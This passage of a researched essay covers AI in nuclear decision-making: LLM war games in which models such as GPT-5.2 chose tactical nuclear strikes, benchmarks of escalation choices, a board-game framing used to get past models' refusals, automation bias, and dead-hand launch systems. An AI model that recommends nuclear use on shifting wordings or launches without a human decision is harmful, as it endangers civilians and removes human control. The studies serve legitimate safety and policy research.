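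The game also included random accidents. Once a side chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents, 46 in all, could only escalate the conflict and that Payne's totals include them. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities.

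The critique is right that these two wars are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. It also notes that even the most aggressive model chose level 450 or higher in at most 11% of its actions. But accidents can't explain the whole result, because several tactical strikes would already be a nuclear war by any ordinary standard.

The models could also make confident but wrong judgments about each other. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, shortly before GPT-5.2 ordered those tactical strikes. A planner who used such games to predict how Country X's leaders would react would get fluent explanations whether or not the prediction was accurate.

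### Earlier and later tests of models

Much of this research began with two studies from 2024, which *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Rivera and colleagues had five language models lead invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were still more common and nuclear use was rare. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers. That game had no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would recommend a nuclear strike.

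Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the countries and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

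The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all the answers in this category were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

The 1.9% figure is a share of choices, while Payne's 95% is a share of games. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each, and a game counted toward the 95% if even one choice was at level 450. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently at each choice, about 45% of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and models, and from Payne's count including threats.

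The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format isn't meant to resemble real use. There was also no correct answer to grade against, so a low rate of nuclear use doesn't prove good judgment.

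Small changes in the instructions had an even larger effect in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models, each run 30 times per condition, advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. The English rate rose to 93% when the prompt also told the model to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when it told the model to reason in Japanese.

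Five of the nine models launched in most runs, regardless of the language. But Touchent designed the game so that launching always guaranteed victory, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians. He also presented it as a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that a simulation's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgment enters into it. This probably applies to Touchent's game.

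None of these studies exactly replicates Payne's war games, and developers have since released newer models. The finding most likely to last is that a model's advice can depend on wording, deadlines and chance. A test of one version of a tool would therefore be weak evidence about the next version, or about the same version with new instructions.

### Slovic and Lin's argument

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. Their 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, connects this risk to human weaknesses.

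Their argument starts with psychic numbing. They add that people under pressure focus on immediate goals, such as saving troops, and lose sight of remote consequences, such as ruined agriculture and famine. AI makes these problems worse, they argue, by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. Some of these will be false or ambiguous, but accurate information can also mislead a frightened official. In their hypothetical military exercise, an AI correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official wonders whether an attack is coming.

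The evidence for the first step is the Iran survey, and Slovic and Lin overstate how general its results are. They report that support for a nuclear strike rose to 40% once participants saw both options, but this happened only among those who had seen the larger strike first. They also say that the larger strike made the smaller one look more attractive. Many participants did describe the smaller strike as the better of the two, but also offering the larger one barely changed overall support for using nuclear weapons.

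Applying the survey's findings to AI is extrapolation. No AI took part, nobody was short of time, and the participants read one short article, not hundreds of conflicting reports. The claim about information overload is still believable, because Carter already struggled with a crowded call in 1977 and a modern staff has far more data. Slovic and Lin are most convincing when they point out that having clear casualty figures didn't settle how much weight the volunteers should give them, a problem that a more accurate tool would not solve.

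### How a tool could steer the person who decides

The president formally makes the decision, but the choice may depend heavily on how a tool presents the options. In the second set of options against Country X, the president could order a conventional attack with a 70% chance of closing the remote airfield, use a small nuclear weapon with a 95% chance of closing it, or issue a warning without a strike. A program could present these facts in different ways without stating anything false.

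| | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The nuclear attack comes first, marked "recommended" | The options appear in no particular order |
| Wording | The conventional attack has a 70% chance of closing the airfield | The conventional attack has a 30% chance of leaving Country X able to strike again |
| Selection | A warning, a conventional attack and one nuclear weapon | A conventional attack, one nuclear weapon and a strike on every airfield |
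| Certainty | 95% | Between 80% and 99%, depending on the state of the runway |

The second selection no longer includes the warning, and the single nuclear weapon is now the moderate choice. The Iran survey gives only mixed support for the idea that including a larger strike makes a smaller one more appealing. Leaving out the warning is a problem either way, because a president can dispute a ranking or ask for a range but probably won't notice a missing option.

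The tool might also influence the president through other people. If five advisers read the same summary from the tool before the call and all recommend the nuclear attack, the president hears five experienced people agree, even if none of them mentions the tool or realizes it influenced them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is how people use and over-rely on it, more than the technology itself. A rule that a person must approve every strike doesn't prevent this, because a person who over-relies on the tool can still give the approval.

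Language models may add their own errors. A model can give two different answers to the same question in equally confident language, so an adviser who asks only once would not see the inconsistency.

### From volunteers to a president

None of these studies can establish how likely a real president would be to order a strike. If 32% of volunteers choose a nuclear strike, a particular president could still be much more or less likely than that to choose one, because some volunteers would almost never do so and others would do so readily. In the Iran survey, people with strongly punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people with the least punitive views. The president's character might therefore matter more than the average effect of any tool.

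The volunteers also knew that nobody would die. Real fear might make a president more cautious, as it may have made Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, or less able to think. A president has trusted advisers, years of experience with intelligence reports that turned out to be wrong, and a family who might die in an attack. Laboratory studies leave out most of this, and we don't know which way that skews the results.

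The war games between models are even less relevant to how a president would decide, because they had no president. No experiment described here gave a person a language model's advice on nuclear use and measured whether the person followed it. Researchers could run one with retired officials in a realistic conference, giving some of them a tool with a planted error. This would not be a real crisis, but it would test whether officials follow a tool's wrong advice, which is what people are worried about.

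### Remedies for over-reliance

Kahn and colleagues recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. For a nuclear conference, showing dissent, hiding a tool's recommendation until advisers have committed to a view, and training staff with faulty outputs seem worth trying. None of the experiments above tested these measures in such a conference, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

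A tool could easily show dissent by running the same question several times and reporting, for example, that three answers favored waiting and two favored a nuclear threat. All five runs agreed on fewer than half of the benchmark's escalation prompts, so a single answer often hides disagreement. But five matching answers would not be independent confirmations, because they come from the same model and share its mistakes. Different models can also share a bias, as the results for North Korea suggest. A named person who disagrees and can explain why would be more useful than the percentage of runs that disagreed.

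Asking advisers to commit to a judgment before they see the tool's answer should protect them from its influence. Suppose a tool and an analyst each judge whether aircraft are present in 100 satellite images. The tool is wrong about 10 of them, and the analyst, working alone, is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tool is right. Suppose also that seeing the tool's answer first makes the analyst drop half of the objections they would otherwise raise.

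| | Analyst judges first | Analyst sees the tool's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that the analyst challenges | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct answers that the analyst challenges | 18 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Disagreements to resolve | 26 | 13 |

Having people form a view before they see the tool's output catches twice as many errors, but it also creates twice as many disagreements with the tool, which is right in most of them. Staff could spend the night resolving these in a regional war, but not in a missile attack, when even hearing every adviser's view would use up most of the president's time. Two or three advisers could still give theirs in about a minute. The rule suits recommendations and rankings but not the warning itself, since nobody can form a view about missiles before hearing that a sensor has detected them.

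Training with faulty outputs would give staff practice in catching errors that may be very rare in daily use. An officer who has seen a tool give 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. An exercise could include a summary that presents one report as three, or a list of options that omits the best one. The errors would have to be realistic, because staff who learn to spot obvious nonsense may still accept a plausible mistake.

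Such training could also teach officers to reject correct warnings if a tool fails in one exercise out of five but only once in a thousand real uses. Trainers should therefore include surprising outputs that turn out to be true, and score officers on how well they check results rather than how often they reject them. The president would also need some of this practice.

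## The case for automatic launch and the objections to it

The tools described so far advise a person, who then decides. A few strategists have proposed letting a machine launch nuclear weapons when no leader is left to order it, or when there is no time to ask one.

An early version of the idea was a criticism. In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a computer linked to enough bombs to destroy the Earth, which would set them off by itself if anyone attacked the United States. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he was mocking the common belief that a nuclear war would be automatic and unstoppable. The serious argument for automatic launch goes like this:

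1. A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it.
2. The enemy may doubt it, because an attack could kill the leaders who would order retaliation, or the survivors might hesitate.
3. A system that launches without those leaders makes retaliation more certain.
4. An enemy who is more certain of retaliation is less likely to attack.

Leaders might hesitate to retaliate. At a Soviet exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defense minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) takes the story from a general who was there. Hesitation can also be rational, because once the enemy has attacked, the threat of retaliation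 has already failed to deter it, and killing millions of its people won't bring back the dead.

Automatic launch adds more to deterrence when enemies doubt that the country would retaliate. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker *G*, retaliation would cause it a loss of *L*, and the probability of retaliation is *p*. The attack is worthwhile on average only if *G* > *p* × *L*. If *L* is ten times *G*, any chance of retaliation above 10% is enough to deter the attacker. Raising *p* from 5% to 90% would therefore deter it, but raising *p* from 90% to 99% would make no difference. Real leaders don't calculate like this, but the argument for automatic launch is much stronger for a country whose enemies think they could prevent retaliation.

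### The Soviet Perimeter system

Viktor Surikov, who spent over 30 years working on Soviet missile systems, said that knowledgeable Soviet officials did not trust those systems to survive an attack and respond effectively. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded collection by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995).

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". It uses command rockets, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order to other missiles. According to a technical history, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the rockets could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields, and missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on November 13, 1984, in which a command rocket ordered a second missile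 to launch. US intelligence tracked both missiles, which were fired 40 minutes apart, but the launches looked unremarkable.

People still had to act at two points. A senior official had to switch the system on before an attack, and would do so only in a crisis. The system would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the leadership, according to Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), which quotes a *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson. If it found signs of an explosion and could not reach the leadership, it transferred authority to a small crew in a protected bunker.

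It is less clear how much the crew had to decide. Blair wrote that they only carried out "certain mechanical procedures". But when Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, who had helped build Perimeter, what he would do alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of a history by David Hoffman, some Soviet officers feared that the operators might have pangs of conscience, and pushed for a design run by computer.

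Former officials disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever deployed that design.

| Witness | Position | Account of the fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | In place, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile-systems specialist | He designed it and his superiors approved it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
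| Andrian Danilevich | Former adviser to the chiefs of the General Staff | The military studied it and stopped because it was "too dangerous and unreliable" |

According to Surikov, the chief of the General Staff rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, who later said in an interview published by Hines and colleagues that the trigger existed. Korobushin also had a motive to exaggerate. The interviewer had just asked him about an American directive on nuclear strategy, and he brought up Dead Hand to show that the directive "would have been futile".

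The technical history supports Surikov and Danilevich. It says Perimeter was originally meant to launch automatically if it received no order to stop within a set time. It also says that by all indications the military never deployed this version, partly for fear that nobody would be able to stop the countdown. The history relies heavily on the work of Blair and Yarynich, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, a system with a human crew seems more likely. Russia is believed to have kept Perimeter in service, but it is unknown which parts now work automatically.

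Two of Perimeter's builders said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of them, from the *Wired* article, saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system could serve this purpose without the enemy knowing about it, which may help explain why the Soviet Union didn't announce it. But an enemy can't be deterred by a system it doesn't know about, so a secret Perimeter gives little support to the four-step argument above.

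### A proposal for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (August 2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system. Their main concern was speed, and they quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

Under their plan, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the launch. It would do more than Perimeter, which acted only after nuclear explosions and did not choose between responses. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summed up the plan as giving AI "control over the launch button".

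Lowther and McGiffin presented automatic launch as one of four options. The other three were to build forces better able to survive a first strike, to adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, or to put missiles close to adversaries to push them into arms control. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that a program can't learn nuclear war by repetition the way another program learned the board game Go. They said they cared less about which option the government chose than about the shrinking time for a decision.

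O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons had not changed the problem much. Russia's Avangard glide weapon is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it would give leaders more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades.

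An AI can't respond to those cruise missiles if no sensor detects them, which is a basic flaw in the proposal. Even if sensors detected one six minutes before impact, the AI would have to order a nuclear strike on very little evidence. A faster decision is useful only when the information is good and the delay comes from people.

O'Brien also doubted that AI would have good information. A Go program can always see every stone, but in a war an enemy might plant false data, and fighting might destroy the sensors and the links that carry their reports. He wanted AI to help people decide rather than decide for them, and he thought it could help analysts connect scattered intelligence. In 1962, for example, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not put them together until January 1963, after the missile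 crisis.

### British voters and MPs

Automation might also make a threat more believable while the leaders are still alive. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands a nuclear threat to a computer might gain the same advantage.

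Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. All participants first read a vague warning from President Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to respond at once with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch by itself if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

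The explicit threats were more effective than the vague one. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The effect of automation was less consistent.

| Automated threat compared with the human-controlled one | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
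|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

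The second survey was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The MPs also read this milder wording, and each saw both versions of the threat. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs amounts to only about ten people, so the result needs to be replicated.

Automation made the MPs more cautious but, strangely, did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one. Backing down may also have been easier to justify to voters if MPs could point to an unprecedented machine.

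The public's fear of accidents also complicates the steering-wheel argument. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it didn't. Backing down therefore reduced the perceived risk no more with the automated system than with Putin in control. People were still more willing to back down when the system was automated, perhaps because the whole situation frightened them more. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a fear of accidents might help the side making the threat.

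These experiments don't test the original case for a dead hand. In them, Russia was the invader, its leader was alive, and it was threatening a nuclear strike in response to conventional weapons. Few people would normally believe such a threat, so automation could make it much more convincing. A promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own capital is far more believable even without automation.

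*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), published in August, calls the effects of automatic launch "meaningful but modest" and says NATO countries should avoid such systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but worry that a country losing a conventional war might try it. They advise NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat, and nuclear-armed states to strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike.

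They also point out a problem that their scenario left out. An enemy couldn't easily verify that such a system existed, since no country would hand over the source code. A government could therefore bluff and get some of the benefit without the danger. But if other countries expect bluffing, they will discount even true claims, and a real system will deter little more than a fake one.

### Mistakes, overrides and responsibility

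An automatic system has to prevent more disasters than it causes. Suppose the chance of an attack on the country's leadership is 1 in 10,000 each year and an automatic system would halve it. If a mistaken launch would be as bad as such an attack, the system is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once in 20,000 years. Engineers would need about 60,000 years of faultless operation to be confident of this, by the statistical rule for rare errors applied earlier to warning software. They could run simulations much faster, but these would include only the mistakes that somebody had thought of.

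Perimeter's design reduced this danger in two ways. First, it waited for nuclear explosions, so false data like those on American screens in 1979 and 1980 should not have set it off. The system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would respond to warning of an attack, so it would be much more exposed to such data. Second, Perimeter stayed off in peacetime, as Korobushin replied when the interviewer asked about earthquakes. But it would be switched on in a crisis, when communications are most likely to fail for other reasons and one side might explode a single weapon without intending an all-out war.

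If nobody can cancel an automatic launch, nobody can correct a mistake. Designers could let leaders cancel it, but this would weaken the threat because an enemy could hope that they would lose their nerve. A partial solution is an override that works only while the leaders are alive and in contact, which is roughly how the original Soviet plan would have worked. This would preserve the threat against an attack that kills the leaders, but they couldn't stop a mistaken launch if they were alive and their communications had failed.

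O'Brien objects on moral grounds that a computer can't be held accountable, so it should never decide whether millions of people die. Supporters could answer that the president who switched the system on would be responsible. That is true, but the president would have decided without knowing who had attacked, how many people were still alive or whether the enemy was offering to stop. Yarynich's uncertainty in the bunker is a weakness if the only aim is deterrence, but once deterrence has failed, it may be the last chance to avoid killing millions of people for no purpose.

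### One destroyed capital, three arrangements

Like automatic launch, the advance permissions that Cold War presidents gave some commanders were meant to allow retaliation after the leaders were dead. Blair called them the American version of the doomsday machine because they applied in similar conditions, when nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil and there was no contact with national leaders. Delegation keeps a person in charge of the decision, but it also means more people could start a nuclear war by misjudgment or without permission.

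In a hypothetical crisis with Country X, a nuclear explosion destroys Washington, kills the president and cuts most communications. In this example, Country X would be responsible in 80 of 100 such cases, and in the other 20 the weapon would have come from another country or a terrorist group.

The automatic system strikes Country X in 98% of cases, whether Country X is guilty or innocent. A commander with advance authority strikes in 90% of the cases where it is guilty and 50% of those where it is innocent. A surviving successor to the president, whom officers take three hours to reach, strikes in 80% of the guilty cases and 10% of the innocent ones.

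| | Automatic system | Commander with advance authority | Surviving successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Before the crisis, when the president switches it on | About an hour after the explosion | Three hours or more after the explosion |
| Evidence available | None about this attack; the system later detects an explosion and lost contact | Warning data and reports from other commands | The same, plus intelligence on the weapon's origin and any message from Country X |
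| Strikes on a guilty Country X | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Strikes on an innocent Country X | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Chance to stop before launch | Only if someone restores contact in time | Yes | Yes |

Replacing the successor with the automatic system adds 14 strikes on a guilty country and 18 on an innocent one. Making retaliation more certain could still be worth it if it prevented enough attacks. But if Country X stood to lose ten times what it could gain, the successor's 80% chance of retaliating would already deter it.

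The result changes if the successor could retaliate only 5% of the time, perhaps because the country had no submarines at sea and only one command post. Automation or delegation might then prevent an attack that would otherwise look worthwhile. The United States is not in that position, because its submarines would very likely survive. But Cortino and Murphy stress that nuclear forces are a usable deterrent only if command authority and communications survive too.

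O'Brien suggests alternatives that address that weakness: mobile command posts, backup communications and sealed instructions aboard submarines, like the letters British prime ministers write for their own submarine commanders. The letters share the main drawback of other forms of delegation, because a prime minister writes them without knowing what the attack will be. O'Brien would also have the next presidential aircraft refuel in flight, which would give a president who got away in time several more hours to find out who had attacked.

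## What states have promised about human control, and how it could be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. Some of these promises cover only the decision, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it. The difference matters because most of the automated tools militaries are considering would produce warnings and advice.

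The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements last reviewed in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus" on human control, with no agreed definitions. Israel and North Korea are missing from this consensus. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, found no clear official position from either country.

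### How far each promise reaches

In a joint paper submitted to a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That October, the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review. It said it would keep a human "in the loop" for these actions, whether the president was deciding to start or to stop using nuclear weapons.

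The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in its report for the 2026 NPT conference, but changed the wording. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions", and dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The new text could mean that a person must approve everything that informs the president, important or not, or that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The administration probably intended no change, but both readings are defensible.

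Congress chose a narrower principle in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it US policy that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use, and that AI "should not compromise" this principle. A law is harder to drop than a conference paper, but "should not compromise" is weaker than a ban, and the principle applies only after the president has decided. The Arms Control Association lists no later defense act. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a firmer rule that would have banned using government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

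Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on even less in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence doesn't mention warning, advice or the sending of an order. Such a narrow statement was probably easier to accept because neither government had to discuss how its own systems worked.

| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves unclear |
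|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether control means more than giving approval |
| Section 1638, US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | How much the person acting must know |
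| China's white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Which systems are relevant |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Whether the advice behind them counts |
| US report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" | How much human involvement is enough |
| Russia's report for the 2026 NPT conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment | Which steps need a person |
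| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as a US official described it | "Major military actions" | Which actions are major, and what "involved" means |

Britain had also promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. This makes clear that political leaders should be in control, but not what a machine may do for them.

Russia's promise is fairly broad, but the head of its land-based missile forces was more guarded in December 2024. According to Su and colleagues, he called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", because the military had not fully studied the technology. He could therefore change his mind once the military has fully studied it.

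In its white paper, China called it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and control the relevant weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". Preventing unauthorized actions would not necessarily rule out a launch by an automatic system, because the launch might be fully authorized if the leaders had switched the system on.

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and has urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon states" only for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan's statement is mostly a demand on others. But Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, also endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. That document repeats the broad wording of 2022.

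### The Trump–Xi agreement

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The administration calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", and Bessent added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons.

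China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together on AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention this agreement. Bessent's remarks are therefore the main evidence for it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

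Trump and Xi may well have agreed on this in conversation. But without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether a particular system would break the agreement, and either government could later deny making a promise. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it is broader than the 2024 statement in one respect, because it would cover a large conventional attack. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" without being in control. The South China Morning Post reported that in the Iran war the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze data and recommend operations. That use would fit Bessent's description as long as an officer approved each operation. The 2024 statement is still the two countries' clearest joint promise about nuclear weapons.

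### In the loop, on the loop

The Defense Department's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", written for weapons in general, requires a person to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. A supervisor "on the loop" can only stop an attack that the weapon has chosen by itself.

If communications failed or a leader could not decide during a nuclear crisis, a system with a human in the loop would keep the missiles in their silos, while one with a human on the loop would launch them.

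The definition is much harder to apply to the "informing" part of the American promise. A program that removes reflections of sunlight from satellite data doesn't attack a target, so it is unclear what a person would have to select or authorize. The table illustrates the problem by applying the most natural reading of each text to four invented cases, though governments could disagree with these readings.

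| Case | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | US report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI filters warning data | Unclear | Not broken | Not broken | Unclear |
| AI ranks the options | Unclear | Not broken | Not broken | Unclear |
| A person approves in ten seconds without seeing the evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Not broken | Unclear |
| A system launches unless someone stops it | Probably broken | Probably broken | Broken | Broken |

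In the filtering case, a program discards satellite signals that it classifies as harmless, and warning officers see only the rest. The Biden–Xi statement allows this because a president still makes the decision, even if the program discards signs of a real attack or passes on a false alarm. The 2022 text might not allow it, since few things are more critical to informing a president than a missile warning. But a government could argue that the officers who study the remaining signals provide the human involvement.

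A very strict reading of the promises of human control would be unworkable, because nobody could approve every flash of heat that a satellite detects. In 1979 and 1980, American duty officers were already holding about seven missile conferences a day. A more practical rule would let a program filter signals but require it to keep the discarded ones where officers could check them. A named officer would also have to approve any change in what the program discards.

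This case may be close to current practice. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the STRATCOM commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The commander did not say whether those data streams included missile warnings.

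In the ranking case, a tool puts the small nuclear strike on Country X's airfield above the conventional attack. If the STRATCOM commander can see the reasons and change the order before briefing the president, there is a good case that a human controls the advice. If the ranking goes straight to the president's screen, the only person involved is the person the tool is meant to inform. The 2022 text doesn't settle whether that is enough, or how early the promise applies. Kimball worries that speed could weaken human oversight of plans as well as decisions, and software might draft an option two years before a president chooses it in a crisis.

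In the ten-second case, the president reads "attack confirmed, option B recommended" and approves it without asking any questions. Section 1638 does not rule this out, because a person has acted. The 2022 and 2024 texts require human "control", which could mean more than pressing a button, but they set no minimum. This case is harder to reconcile with Russia's promise than with the American ones, because Russia's mentions judgment as well as involvement.

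A system that launches unless someone stops it breaks the American promise of a human in the loop. It also violates section 1638, since failing to press a stop button isn't a "positive human action". The Biden–Xi statement may have a loophole because, as Su and colleagues point out, some governments may think a human on the loop is enough for "human control". A leader could also claim to have made the decision by switching the system on. The Perimeter system could be compatible with Russia's promise if the bunker crew can refuse to launch, but hardly if they only carry out mechanical steps.

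The American promise also applies to stopping a U.S. nuclear attack. Su and colleagues suggest adapting the "kill switch" idea from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies committed to having a way to shut down systems with intolerable risks. Officers could use such a switch to turn off a faulty warning tool without breaking the promise. But a program that canceled a president's strike by itself would break the promise, because no person would have decided to stop.

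All these promises are about machines, so they do not restrain a reckless leader. For example, a president could order a nuclear strike in a rage, without asking anyone for advice, and not break any of them.

### What would make control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" is common in the debate over autonomous conventional weapons, which states have discussed in United Nations forums since 2014. In a 2024 UN report that Su and colleagues summarize, states considered it necessary for people to have enough information about a weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They also thought people should be able to use their judgment, limit the targets and the scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the weapon. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight, so people would have to exercise all of this control before launch.

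For a president, or an officer who confirms a warning, control would require at least four things.

The person deciding needs enough time to make a check that could change the decision. In Blair's reconstruction of a 30-minute attack, the radar checks are complete by about minute 15. A president who approved a launch at minute 10 would not have the full radar evidence, however carefully they had considered the satellite data. A decision to kill millions of people also needs more time than a decision to wait for another report, for which ten seconds may be enough.

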